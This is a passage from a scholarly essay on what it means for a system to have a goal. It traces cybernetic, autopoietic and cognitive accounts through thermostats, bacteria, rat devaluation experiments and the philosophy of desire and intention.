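Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built teaching machines, took up the question in a 1969 paper, "The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences", whose subtitle included the phrase "extending the meaning of 'goal'". He thought a fixed target suits a thermostat but misses much of what people do, because they often begin with a goal they cannot state exactly and revise it as they go. For example, someone who asks an architect for a comfortable house learns what she wants partly by seeing what the architect draws.

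In the 1950s Pask had built a machine, Musicolour, that turned a musician's playing into coloured lights. If the playing became repetitive, the machine gradually stopped responding, and the musician had to try something new to bring the lights back. Nobody could have specified the outcome of a performance beforehand. One could object that Musicolour did have a fixed goal, variety in the music, and that Pask had chosen it.

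Pask distinguished the purpose *for* a system, which a designer or user gives it, from the purpose *in* the system. An observer of what he called a "taciturn" system asserts or discovers a goal and then treats it as the system's own. An observer of a "language-oriented" system can ask it what the goal is or propose another, and the system can describe goals of its own. A rat is taciturn in this sense, but the man whom Cziko imagined walking down the street is not, because an investigator could ask him whether he wants the exercise.

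Asking people about their goals is a feedback process in Pask's theory of conversation, which Glanville (2004) summarises in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*. The listener builds an understanding of what the speaker says, rather than receiving a meaning carried by the words, and offers it back. The speaker compares this with what he meant and tries again if the two differ. Asking gives better evidence of a goal than watching someone walk, although people can lie about their goals or be wrong about them. Creatures that cannot talk cannot be asked, so Pask's distinction leaves the observer to decide what their goals are.

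### The observer inside the system

In 1968 Margaret Mead gave the opening address to the new American Society for Cybernetics under the title "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", which Heinz von Foerster had suggested. She urged the society to organise itself on cybernetic principles. Scott writes in *Second-order cybernetics* that von Foerster generalised the idea in 1974. First-order cybernetics studies observed systems, and second-order cybernetics studies observing systems, which include the cybernetician.

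The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour depended on the phrase "may be interpreted". In *Ethics and Second order Cybernetics*, von Foerster attributes a version of the phrase to Wiener and takes it to mean that systems behaving this way look as if they pursued a purpose. If so, an account of the purpose has to mention the observer to whom they look that way.

Glanville, who trained as an architect and became one of the movement's main theorists, applied this to the thermostat. Because the switch on the wall and the heat from the boiler affect each other, he concluded that neither is the controller and that they share control. This leaves out the dial, which sets the temperature the system keeps. Warming the room does not turn the dial, so that influence runs only one way.

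Glanville argued, more radically, that goals and purposes are features of first-order systems only. An observer who sees a yacht as making for a buoy has to distinguish the two and connect them, and Glanville thought that only someone outside both could do this. Second-order cybernetics places the observer inside the system, where he affects it and it affects him, so he can no longer make that separation. Glanville did not deny that a second-order system may have a goal, but he held that we could never know whether it does.

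Taking part does not seem to prevent an observer from seeing a goal. A tennis player affects her opponent with every stroke, and so learns a good deal about what he is trying to do. Powers's test for the controlled variable works only because the investigator interferes.

Glanville raises a better problem in *A Ship without a Rudder*. We judge a system stable by reference to a goal, so the goal has to be stable too, and by the same reasoning it needs a goal of its own. Either the series never ends, or some goal is its own goal, or the system and its goal serve as goals for each other. The argument makes sense for a householder who sets the dial to 20 for comfort, since one can ask what the comfort is for. It is an odd account of buoys, because a chain and a concrete block hold a buoy in place. The paper also raises a difficulty for the view that purposes depend on onlookers. Glanville points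 out that the yacht's helmsman is an observer too. He has to decide that the buoy is the goal, and the people watching from the shore are irrelevant to him.

### Autopoiesis without purpose

The movement's best-known sentence, "Anything said is said by an observer," comes from *Biology of Cognition* (1970) by the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Over the next few years, Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela developed the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. The chemical reactions in a cell make its enzymes and its membrane. The enzymes keep the reactions going, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. This network produces itself, whereas a car factory produces cars and depends on people to build and repair it.

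In the 1970s Maturana and Varela, who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, argued that describing how a cell's processes produce one another now is enough to say what kind of system it is. A purpose or function relates a process to something further, such as a later state or a larger whole. They argued that an observer who can see both makes this connection, and that the cell works without it. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, Maturana and Varela (1980) therefore concluded that neither teleology nor teleonomy, Pittendrigh's replacement for it, is needed to understand how living things are organised. Biologists may still use such words, but as part of their own descriptions rather than as features of the organism. In the introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana recalls deciding that any attempt to characterise living systems by purpose or function "was doomed to fail".

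The argument that purposes exist only in an observer's description has to rest on the claim that purposes are relations. The fact that observers make all descriptions is not enough, because observers also describe cells as having membranes, and nobody concludes that the membranes exist only in the description. But even if purposes are relations, relations can hold without anyone noticing them. For example, the heart supplied the liver with blood long before physiologists connected the two.

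The most damaging objection to Maturana's view starts from his own text. He writes that the observer is a living system and that whatever applies to living systems applies to the observer. So if living systems have no purposes of their own, neither does the biologist who describes a frog. Yet people describe things in order to tell somebody something. If the biologist's purpose exists only in a second observer's description, then the second observer's purpose exists only in a third's, and so on. Either some observer in the series has a purpose that doesn't depend on being described, or none of them has a purpose. Maturana could accept the second option and treat language as one more way in which organisms coordinate their behaviour, but then he could no longer say that purpose belongs to the observer.

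### Varela changes his mind

Varela came to disagree with his earlier view. In 1991 he wrote that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. He went further in "Life after Kant", written with the biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber and published in 2002, a year after Varela's death. They drew on Kant's idea that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another and on Jonas's argument from need. They concluded that a self-producing system does have a purpose of its own, which is to go on existing, and that its surroundings become good or bad for it in relation to that purpose.

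Weber and Varela relied on the same biology as before, but they treated self-production as the source of purpose, whereas in the 1970s it had been taken to make purpose superfluous. In terms of Glanville's regress, they chose the circle, in which a system's goal is to maintain itself, so nobody outside has to set it.

This account needs something more, because a candle flame also helps to keep itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in the air it burns. The American psychologist Mark Bickhard has long contrasted the flame with a bacterium, which can change what it does when conditions worsen, whereas the flame can only burn down as the wax runs out. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo found a similar gap in autopoiesis. A cell either produces itself or does not, so the concept leaves no room for a cell to be doing worse while still alive. He added a requirement he called *adaptivity*,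 that the system must register when it is heading towards the limits of its survival and act to turn back.

This brings back control by error, and Di Paolo's limits closely resemble Ashby's essential variables. Ashby chose the limits of his homeostat, but no one chooses an organism's limits, such as the body temperature at which a person dies.

### Starting, adjusting and stopping

The goal of staying alive is too general to explain why someone at a party is looking for ginger ale. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) try to connect specific goals like this one to the general goal of staying alive. They propose that behaviour has an organisation of its own, a web of habits that support one another much as the processes in a cell do. A habit strengthens itself each time someone performs it, but Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit on its own to a parasite.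 In their account, only a whole web of habits gives an agent an identity to maintain. Maintaining that identity is the highest goal, and more specific goals are nested below it.

Like Heylighen, they describe a goal as an attractor, but they recognise that this is not enough. If a goal were simply the state where a system ends up, no system could fail, and every animal's main goal would be to die. Goals also disappear once we reach them, unlike the bottom of a bowl, which is a permanent attractor. So they call a goal a *transient* attractor and add three conditions on the behaviour as a whole.

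The first is *initiation*. The goal must shape the behaviour from its beginning, even if only gradually. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on the pavement bends down in order to pick it up, but finding it was not the goal of her walk.

During *modulatory execution*, the agent compensates for small disturbances and can switch to another method when something blocks the way. This is close to what Nagel meant by persistence and plasticity.

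*Meaningful termination* adds most to earlier accounts. An agent that succeeds has to stop and turn to something else that fits its other goals. After a failure, it may adjust its action, try another method, or give up and pursue a different means to the same higher goal. If there is no ginger ale in the fridge, the guest looks in the pantry, then goes to a shop, then to a café. Repeating an action can also qualify, as when someone knocks on a door several times. A faulty washing machine that repeatedly runs the same programme does not qualify, because the result does not affect what it does next.

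Barandiaran and Rama apply the conditions to a mistake that Jean Piaget studied in infants of 8 to 12 months. An adult shows an infant a toy and hides it at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later the infant searches at A. More trials at A make the mistake more common, and older infants make it only after a longer wait. Infants stop making it at about 12 months.

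Piaget explained the mistake in terms of how infants represent hidden objects. But infants who stand for the B trials do much better than those who sit, and infants do not reliably make the mistake when they only have to look, not reach. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who held that the repeated trials build up a habit of reaching to A, which outweighs a short-lived memory of the toy at B.

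The infant sets out towards the hiding place to get the toy. Younger babies, who cannot get to either place, do not begin the search and so cannot fail at it. If the target moves while infants are on their way to it, they change course. After a wrong search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find something. They often repeat the mistake for five to seven trials before searching correctly.

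The evidence is weakest for the most original parts of the account. The claim that some infants go straight from A to B after failing rests on private remarks by experimenters, and few researchers have studied how infants give up. Barandiaran and Rama rely on other studies, of infants on slopes and stairs, for the ability to get round obstacles. No experiment has checked all the conditions in the same children, so the case is more an illustration of the account than a test of it.

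The example does raise a question that simple error control handles badly. The infant's hand reaches A quite accurately, so if A is the reference value, it is unclear where the mistake lies. Barandiaran and Rama locate it in a lack of coordination, both between looking and reaching and between reaching and the goal of getting the toy. Powers could have given a similar answer, that a higher loop concerned with the toy has sent a lower loop the wrong reference value. A hierarchy of control loops could also try another method or drop a goal. So could a robot vacuum cleaner that goes round a chair, abandons a blocked room and cleans the next one. Barandiaran and Rama would exclude the robot because its designers gave it its goals and failure does it no harm. That exclusion depends on self-maintenance and only a little on the three conditions.

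### The charge of modelling organisms on artefacts

Nahas thinks cybernetics went wrong by starting from machines. He uses the term *artefact model* for treating living things as though someone had designed them, and he considers the 1943 paper a paradigm case. Following Kant, he holds that organisms raise two problems: how the intricate order of their parts arose, and how to explain their pursuit of ends. Darwin's theory is the usual solution to the first. A watch also has intricately ordered parts, so comparing organisms with watches may help with the problem of order, but it does not help explain the pursuit of ends.

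He then argues that if a knife gets its purpose from the people who make or use it, its function can be understood only in terms of an agent's goal. The functions of artefacts therefore cannot explain what it is for an agent to have a goal.

Nahas's argument is persuasive about functions, but the 1943 paper had kept a machine's use separate from its goal. The influence also ran in both directions, since Ashby modelled his machine on Cannon's account of the body. Nahas is more convincing on the question of whose goal it is. The loop explains how a torpedo pursues a ship, but it would explain the pursuit of a whale equally well, so it does not explain why the ship is the target.

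Nahas also finds self-maintenance theories unsatisfactory. In his view, they say a good deal about what makes a system purposive but allow it too few purposes. They have difficulty with Pacific salmon, which stop eating when they return to their home streams, spawn, and die within weeks, because this behaviour does not keep the salmon alive. Nahas proposes that an agent is something that pursues a *way of life*, made up of many activities over its whole life cycle, and the salmon's clearly includes spawning. The idea builds on an "ecological" account of agency that, he acknowledges, risks leaving it unclear which things count as agents. A river also does much the same things year after year, and one would have to explain why it has no way of life without simply assuming that it is not an agent.

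### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then swims off in a roughly random direction. It is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this by suddenly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant. For a while the bacteria hardly tumbled, although the solution was the same in every direction. In a gradient, rising sugar delays the next tumble, so runs up the gradient last longer and the cell drifts towards the source.

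If the concentration stays constant at any level, the rate of tumbling returns to normal. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues argued that the cell does this by integral control, the method of Maxwell's true governors. The internal loop holds receptor activity at a reference value, and nothing in the cell specifies how much sugar there should be.

Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. This finding distinguishes between explanations of its behaviour that otherwise sound alike.

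| Account | The bacterium's goal | If the chemical is useless to it |
|---|---|---|
| Control by error, as in 1943 | The place where the chemical is strongest | It succeeds by getting there |
| Control of perception | A certain rate of increase in what its receptors register | It succeeds while the concentration rises |
| Pask's taciturn system | Whatever goal the biologist finds or asserts | That depends on the biologist |
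| Autopoiesis in the 1970s | None outside the biologist's description | The cell makes no mistake |
| Self-maintenance | To keep itself going, with sugar as a means | It makes a mistake |
| Way of life | To live as such bacteria live, which includes feeding | It makes a mistake |

The first two rows differ when the cell reaches the top of the gradient. An observer who thinks the goal is a place will say the cell has arrived. But Richard Marken and Powers, who modelled the bacterium in 1989, treated it as controlling the rate at which the concentration changes. At the top the concentration can rise no further, so by their account the cell is failing, and that is why it keeps tumbling.

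Barandiaran and Rama reserve their kind of teleology for animals whose nervous systems support a web of habits. Even without that restriction, the bacterium would do poorly on their conditions. It corrects its course, but it has few other methods to try and does not turn to anything else when it reaches the top of the gradient.

Calling the pursuit of a useless chemical a mistake seems right, and only the accounts in the last two rows of the table allow it. But it is not obvious that theories of self-maintenance can call it one. A cell in Adler's laboratory might divide without its swimming ever bringing it food. What swimming did for the cell's ancestors can explain why it swims, but that explanation appeals to natural selection, which theories of self-maintenance were meant to do without. Their defenders can say instead that such swimming tends to lead to food where these bacteria normally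 live.

Some bacteria fit the theory better. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* responds largely to changes in its energy supply, and in 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a simulation of a cell that does the same. The simulated cell's tumbling depends on how well its metabolism is running, so it does not swim toward a chemical it cannot use. The feedback loop in such a cell measures, among other things, the cell's own upkeep. *E. coli* responds mostly to the chemicals themselves, whether or not they benefit it.

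## Why a cybernetic goal is not a desire

A bacterium that steers by its own energy supply has a goal on most cybernetic accounts, but few people would say that it wants anything. Goals and desires are harder to tell apart in people, who mostly pursue what they want. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2014) starts from a more general notion of a goal, which he calls "not fully common sense", and treats desires as one kind of goal among several. He thinks a theory of behaviour should not start from desire, although everyday psychology does.

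### Goals that nobody enjoys

Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, define a goal as an internal representation that anticipates a state of the world and can direct an agent's behaviour towards bringing that state about. They say cybernetics inspired this notion, and their sources include Rosenblueth as well as Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who give the example of a carpenter checking a nail before and after each blow. The representation need not be in words. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, points out that the carpenter can compare the nail he sees with a mental image.

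In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) uses the word "desire" only for goals that arise within a person and are pleasant to imagine. Other goals come from bodily needs, which people feel as a present discomfort, or from requests, promises, duties and norms. Many of these, such as filling in a tax return, are unpleasant. Some goals are not felt at all. People say they feel a desire or a need, but nobody says "I feel the intention". Castelfranchi thinks people are aware of their intentions, but he leaves open how far goals can drive behaviour without awareness.

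A goal may also start out as somebody else's. When a customer orders tea, the waiter takes on the goal that she gets tea, though he may not be thirsty or care whether she is. Castelfranchi calls this *goal adoption*. The waiter has the goal because he believes the customer has it, and he will drop it if she changes her mind. He probably adopts it to earn his wages, though he may do so out of kindness.

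Finally, people can have goals they do not pursue. Castelfranchi counts the wish for a sunny day as a goal, although we can only hope for it. This example fits badly with cybernetics because in the 1943 paper the remaining error had to control what the object did, and a wish for sunshine does not control behaviour. Someone with this wish might clear the sky if she could, and she may already use the goal when she looks out of the window and is disappointed. But she then uses it to judge the weather rather than to correct her behaviour.

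### Keeping to an unwelcome speed limit

Suppose the council lowers the speed limit on an empty country road from 50 miles an hour to 30. A driver thinks the new limit is absurd and would enjoy driving at 50, but she keeps to 30. Like Cziko's driver who kept to 65, she uses the pedal to bring the speedometer's reading back to her reference value, now 30. She would make the same corrections if she loved driving slowly, because they depend only on the difference between the reading and the reference value.

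The council set the goal that governs the driver's speed. Pursuing it gives her no pleasure, and she may forget it after the first mile, while her desire is to drive at 50. In belief-desire theories, as Castelfranchi describes them, a norm can only make some of a person's desires impossible to satisfy or not worth satisfying. He thinks it can also give the person a new goal, which she may decide to pursue or ignore.

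A defender of everyday psychology will reply that a desire does govern the driver's speed, because she wants to avoid a fine. That may be true, and we can check it with a method much like Powers's test for the controlled variable, by telling her that the police have switched off the cameras. If she speeds up, avoiding the fine was her motive. If she stays at 30, she may be driving out of habit or think that people should obey traffic laws. Castelfranchi insists on this distinction because someone can expect punishment for breaking a rule and still keep it for another reason.

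If she stays at 30 out of respect for the law, the defender can say that she *wants* to obey it. Philosophers do use "want" this broadly. In 1963 Donald Davidson used "pro attitude" for anything that inclines a person towards an action, including moral views as well as urges. In this sense, everyone who acts on purpose wants something, so the unwelcome speed limit is not a counterexample.

The example of the driver therefore shows only that a goal need not be a desire in the narrow sense of finding something attractive. Her car's cruise control is a better example of a goal that is not a desire even in the broad sense. When set to 30, it has the same reference value as she does and makes much the same corrections, but it has no attitude towards driving at 30 and no beliefs about what will happen if it opens the throttle.

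Castelfranchi has not always used "desire" in the narrow sense. In 2006 Paglieri and Castelfranchi called every active goal a desire, which would make the driver's goal of keeping to 30 a desire too.

### Building an intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind, as basic as a belief or a desire. Someone may desire both to go to Naples tomorrow and to stay at home, but he cannot sensibly intend both. Once he intends to go, he stops considering whether to go, starts working out how to get there, and rules out conflicting plans.

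Computer scientists, notably Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, turned this account into *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) models of artificial agents. Such a program stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires for states it might bring about, and intentions, which are the options it has committed to. In each cycle it updates its beliefs, considers its options and takes the next step of a plan. Because of its commitments, it doesn't have to reconsider everything at every step.

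In many models of this kind, a goal is a desire that the agent has selected. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009), for instance, takes it as universally accepted that beliefs influence which desires an agent adopts as goals. Castelfranchi instead uses "goal" as the general term and "desire" for a special case. This part of the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. The more substantial question is whether a theory needs intention as a basic state.

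Paglieri and Castelfranchi compare intentions to molecules, with goals and beliefs as the atoms, and describe how a goal passes through four stages.

| Stage | What the agent must believe | The goal becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Something has made the goal relevant | Active |
| Evaluation | It is possible, but has not happened yet and will not happen by itself | Pursuable |
| Deliberation | The cost is acceptable and no preferred goal conflicts with it | Chosen |
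| Checking | The agent has the skill, the opportunity and a means | Ready to carry out |

Suppose a man in Rome hears that his sister in Naples is ill, and the goal of seeing her becomes active. If he learned that she was already on a train to Rome, he would have no reason to travel. He has a concert ticket for the same evening but decides his sister matters more. He then checks that the trains are running and that he can afford the fare.

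Let p be his seeing his sister and A his taking the train. Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that he has an intention for the future if and only if

p is a chosen goal, A is a chosen goal, and he believes that A is a means to p.

When it is time to leave and A has passed the last stage, he has an intention for the present. An intention contains two goals, an outcome and an action, and each can fail without the other. He may miss the train, or he may catch it and find that his sister has gone to stay with friends. *Intentions in the Light of Goals* also distinguishes these two kinds of failure, and repeats that an intention need not begin with a desire. A, for example, may dislike both Naples and his sister but go because he thinks a brother should.

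The analysis explains well why intentions depend on beliefs. If the man hears that his sister has recovered, he will probably drop the goal because he no longer holds the belief that supported it. The analysis explains less well why people stick to an intention when they would choose differently if they started afresh. Paglieri and Castelfranchi list this persistence among their unsolved problems, and Bratman could reply that it is his main reason for treating intention as basic. They are also unsure whether the four stages happen in order or at the same time.

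A thermostat has nothing like these stages. A person chooses its reference value, and the thermostat cannot discard that value when the house is empty.

### Functions and expected results

Castelfranchi separates goals from functions, as he and Rosaria Conte did in their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*. A behaviour may have an effect that keeps it going, although nobody represents that effect. Suppose a shopkeeper greets her customers by name because she likes them. The greetings bring customers back, which keeps the shop open and lets her go on greeting them. Keeping the shop open is a function of her greetings, but her goal is to be friendly. According to Castelfranchi, psychologists often mistake such functions for unconscious intentions.

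An expected result is easy to confuse with a goal because the agent represents both. Castelfranchi describes a type of rule called an *anticipatory classifier*: in condition C, do A and expect E. The condition triggers the action, and the expectation serves only to strengthen or weaken the rule. For example, an experienced driver sees a red light, brakes and expects the car to slow down. As a learner he had to decide to stop, but now the light triggers the braking. When an agent acts on a goal, it first compares the world with the goal and looks for something to do if the two don't match.

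This difference should show when the expected result does not come. If an agent has a goal, it should try other means, as James's frog did under the jar. If it has only a rule with an expectation attached, the rule should weaken. Castelfranchi uses the distinction to explain why people sometimes act against their own intentions. Someone with social anxiety may mean to stay at a party and still leave early, because leaving has always brought relief. The expected relief keeps the habit going, but it is not what she is trying to achieve. He offers this as a guess, noting that he is not a clinical psychologist.

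Even when people act on a goal, they foresee and welcome results that do not motivate them. The man going to Naples may look forward to the coffee, but he would go without it. Castelfranchi defines motivating results as those that are necessary and sufficient for the decision. By this standard, someone who expects thanks for helping a stranger may still be acting unselfishly if she would have helped anyway. The definition works less well when a person has two reasons and either would have been enough. If the man would have gone for his sister alone or for the coffee alone, neither result was necessary, although both seem to be among his reasons.

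### Does the rat want the pellet?

Animals cannot explain their reasons, so psychologists use experiments to infer them. Blaisdell (2008) describes operant learning, in which an animal's own acts bring rewards, as having three elements: a stimulus, a response and an outcome. On Thorndike's account, the outcome strengthens the link from the stimulus to the response and then plays no further part. In Dickinson's test, an experimenter spoils the food after training to find out whether the outcome still matters when a rat presses the lever.

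In 1981 Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave others an aversion to the free food. When the experimenters returned the lever, it no longer delivered anything.

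The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Since no food arrived during the test, they could not have learned then that pressing led to food they disliked. They must have combined two earlier lessons, that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Thorndike's law does not predict the result, because the illness followed eating and did not weaken the link between the lever and the press.

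Adams then varied the amount of training in a study published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The same movement can therefore depend on the value of its outcome early in training and become a habit later.

Another kind of experiment breaks the link between the action and the outcome. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, with a 5 per cent chance of water in each second they pressed. When he made water equally likely in seconds without a press, they pressed much less. Water was still as likely as before to follow a press, but pressing no longer made it more likely.

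In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson combined the two methods into a test of folk psychology. They proposed that an animal's action calls for an explanation by belief and desire only if it depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. Experimenters can test for the desire by changing the value of the food, and for the belief by changing the link between the action and the food. A moderately trained rat's lever-pressing passes both tests.

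An animal that runs towards food may not be acting on a desire for it. Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a food bowl moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached it, and came closer when the chick backed away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, and got food only about 30 per cent of the time. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that this might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching leads to food.

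In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) answered with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. Under a new arrangement, pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, and then it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been acting on a belief about what pecking does, getting food by holding back should have taught it to hold back, but each time the food restored the pecking.

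The chick chasing the bowl shows how much a cybernetic goal can differ from a desire. In an ordinary farmyard, a chick's distance from food controls its running, and the running reduces the distance, as the 1943 definition requires. Hershberger reversed one link in this loop and turned negative feedback into positive feedback, much as a microscope does with a student's hand movements. The student learns to reverse her movements within days, but the chicks mostly kept running the wrong way. They may still have wanted the food, but the experiment suggests that this desire, together with a belief about how to get the food, does not explain their running.

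Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal may fail such a test for other reasons. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that when rats had learned to press for sugar solution while hungry, making them thirsty affected their pressing only if they had already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Bernard Balleine later found, similarly, that reducing rats' hunger made them work less for pellets only if they had eaten pellets before in that less hungry state.

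These findings also bear on the difference between regulation and desire. A rat seems to need experience to learn how good a particular food or drink is when its body is in a particular condition. A thirsty rat is short of water whether or not it has drunk sugar solution while thirsty before, so the shortage alone does not seem to determine what the rat wants.

Later work confirmed the main result. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to get one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. When they made one food aversive, the rats mainly reduced the action that had produced it, so they had not just lost interest in the box. The effect of long training is less certain, at least in people. A 2009 study found that people, too, became less sensitive to the value of the outcome with more training. But in 2018 five experiments by Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed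 to show this, and a 2022 project in four laboratories found no overall effect. These results cast doubt on how quickly people form habits, but not on the finding that rats with little training take account of what their actions produce.

It is less clear that a rat needs a belief to pass. In the early 1990s Dickinson and Balleine proposed an "associative-cybernetic" model, in which the sight of the lever activates the idea of pressing it, which activates the idea of the pellet. If the rat finds the pellet attractive, its reward system feeds excitation back to the response, and the rat presses. This feedback strengthens a response rather than reducing an error, so the model is cybernetic in a looser sense than a thermostat is.

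Psychologists disagree about whether such a chain of associations amounts to believing that pressing causes food. Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that neither associations nor reasons explain every purposive action. Hurley allows in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons that apply only in a particular context, without the general concepts people use. On her view, a rat could press for a reason even if it could not use the same knowledge anywhere else.

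### Bennett and Dennett on thermostats

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, agrees with Castelfranchi that desire is one kind of goal. But for Bennett, desires differ from other goals in degree, and the difference has nothing to do with pleasure. He thinks this difference matters much less than a good theory of goals in general. In his own theory, roughly, an animal has eating as a goal if it does whatever it registers as leading to food, provided that it is able to. Registering is similar to believing but simpler. The theory needs it because someone could decide to feed an animal only when it lies down and stands up three times, and the animal would not do this unless it had some way of finding out that this would lead to food.

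Bennett explains a wide range of behaviour by goals, but not a thermostat's. His example in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* keeps a room near 68 °F with a switch that closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. This mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so Bennett thinks we should not explain its behaviour by a goal of 68 degrees. His *unity condition* says that a goal explains a set of actions only if no single mechanical rule covers them all. A chameleon whose tongue simply shoots out to wherever a fly appears fails this condition, but an animal that finds rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and catches them by running, digging or swimming, meets it. We can predict that the animal will go after the next rabbit without knowing which muscles it will use.

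Bennett's condition conflicts with the 1943 account because it rules out single mechanisms, and a simple feedback loop is one. The condition works less well for many thermostats considered together. One may use a metal strip that bends and another an electronic sensor, but "it keeps the room near 68" describes both despite their different mechanisms. Bennett can accept this because he judges each system separately, but he then has to explain why a goal description that is useful for a whole class of machines is false of every machine in it.

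The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes desires more widely. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. A thermostat barely qualifies, because we gain little by treating it as an agent. If he is right, a thermostat's reference value differs from a human desire only in degree.

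Bennett objects that Dennett gives no clear rule for when to prefer a simpler explanation. If an animal always makes the same movement when it smells a leopard, that alone doesn't show whether it is trying to escape from leopards. To find out, researchers have to give it other signs of a leopard, such as a sound, or block its usual escape. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, examined Dennett's case for using intentional language more widely. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, reports Heyes's complaint that Dennett suggested too few experiments, but thinks it may be too harsh, since he did suggest some.

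A person's desire leads to action only together with beliefs about how to satisfy it, a difference from thermostats that Dennett's scale also tends to hide. An observer therefore has to know the person's beliefs to infer the desire from behaviour, and has to know the desire to infer the beliefs. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes this the basis of his method. A man who stirs salt into his coffee may want it sweet and think the salt is sugar. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer can get the temperature wrong in a similar way, but it cannot be wrong about what heaters do, because it has no beliefs about heaters. A desire also depends on how someone thinks of its object. Someone may want to meet Margaret Thatcher without wanting to meet Britain's first female prime minister, if he does not know that they are the same person. A thermostat's goal does not depend on how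 the temperature is described, so a thermostat set to 20 °C is also set to 68 °F.

### What a set-point leaves out

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher unrelated to the critic of 1950, asked what must be added to a goal to make an action. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), from which Bennett took the basis of his theory, Taylor argued that we ordinarily explain what people do teleologically, by saying that they did something because it was needed for some end. But he did not think that fitting this form of explanation was enough to make something an action or a desire. The pupil, for example, narrows in bright light, which limits how much light reaches the retina. We can describe this as happening for the sake of an end, but we don't *do* it in the way we close our eyes.

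Taylor holds that an action is directed by its own nature, not just because a certain kind of law covers it. Ordinary language places the source of this direction "inside" the agent. He is surely right that people distinguish someone's pupils narrowing from someone closing their eyes, and feedback diagrams of the two would not show the difference. But "inside" is a metaphor, and a thermostat's setting is also inside the thermostat. A desire also has a role in justifying what someone does. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) points out that when we hear that a woman crossed the road because she wanted to be on the other side, we ask whether this wish justifies crossing in the circumstances.

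Castelfranchi and Paglieri took their concept of a goal from cybernetics, but they have warned against reducing it to control. In *More than control freaks*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008) criticised Susan Hurley's model of social understanding, in which goals appear only as part of a homeostatic mechanism. They argued that people also use goals to evaluate things, and that goals motivate them. Someone who has the goal of living somewhere quiet uses it to judge every flat she visits, before she has any behaviour to correct. The goal also motivates her to keep looking and to pay more rent than she would like.

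A control system can include some of this. Carver and Scheier tried to explain feelings this way, with a second loop that compares progress with expected progress. But an error by itself gives only the size of a deviation, not its importance. When a ship is 10 degrees off course, its autopilot makes the same correction whether the ship is heading for open water or a reef. A person who falls short of two goals and has time for only one has to decide which matters more, and she can't decide that from the sizes of the two errors.

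## What common sense already knows about goals and feedback

Castelfranchi thinks that everyday understanding only partly covers the general, cybernetic concept of a goal. Experiments can test this, but they have to distinguish the ability to recognise a goal from the ability to understand feedback. Someone may see at once that a frog is trying to escape from a jar without knowing that feedback guides its movements. People attribute goals very freely and from very early in life, but many well-educated adults misjudge simple feedback loops.

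### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the film-makers moved slightly between exposures.

Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, she goes indoors to get out of the way, and the weaker man lets her out.

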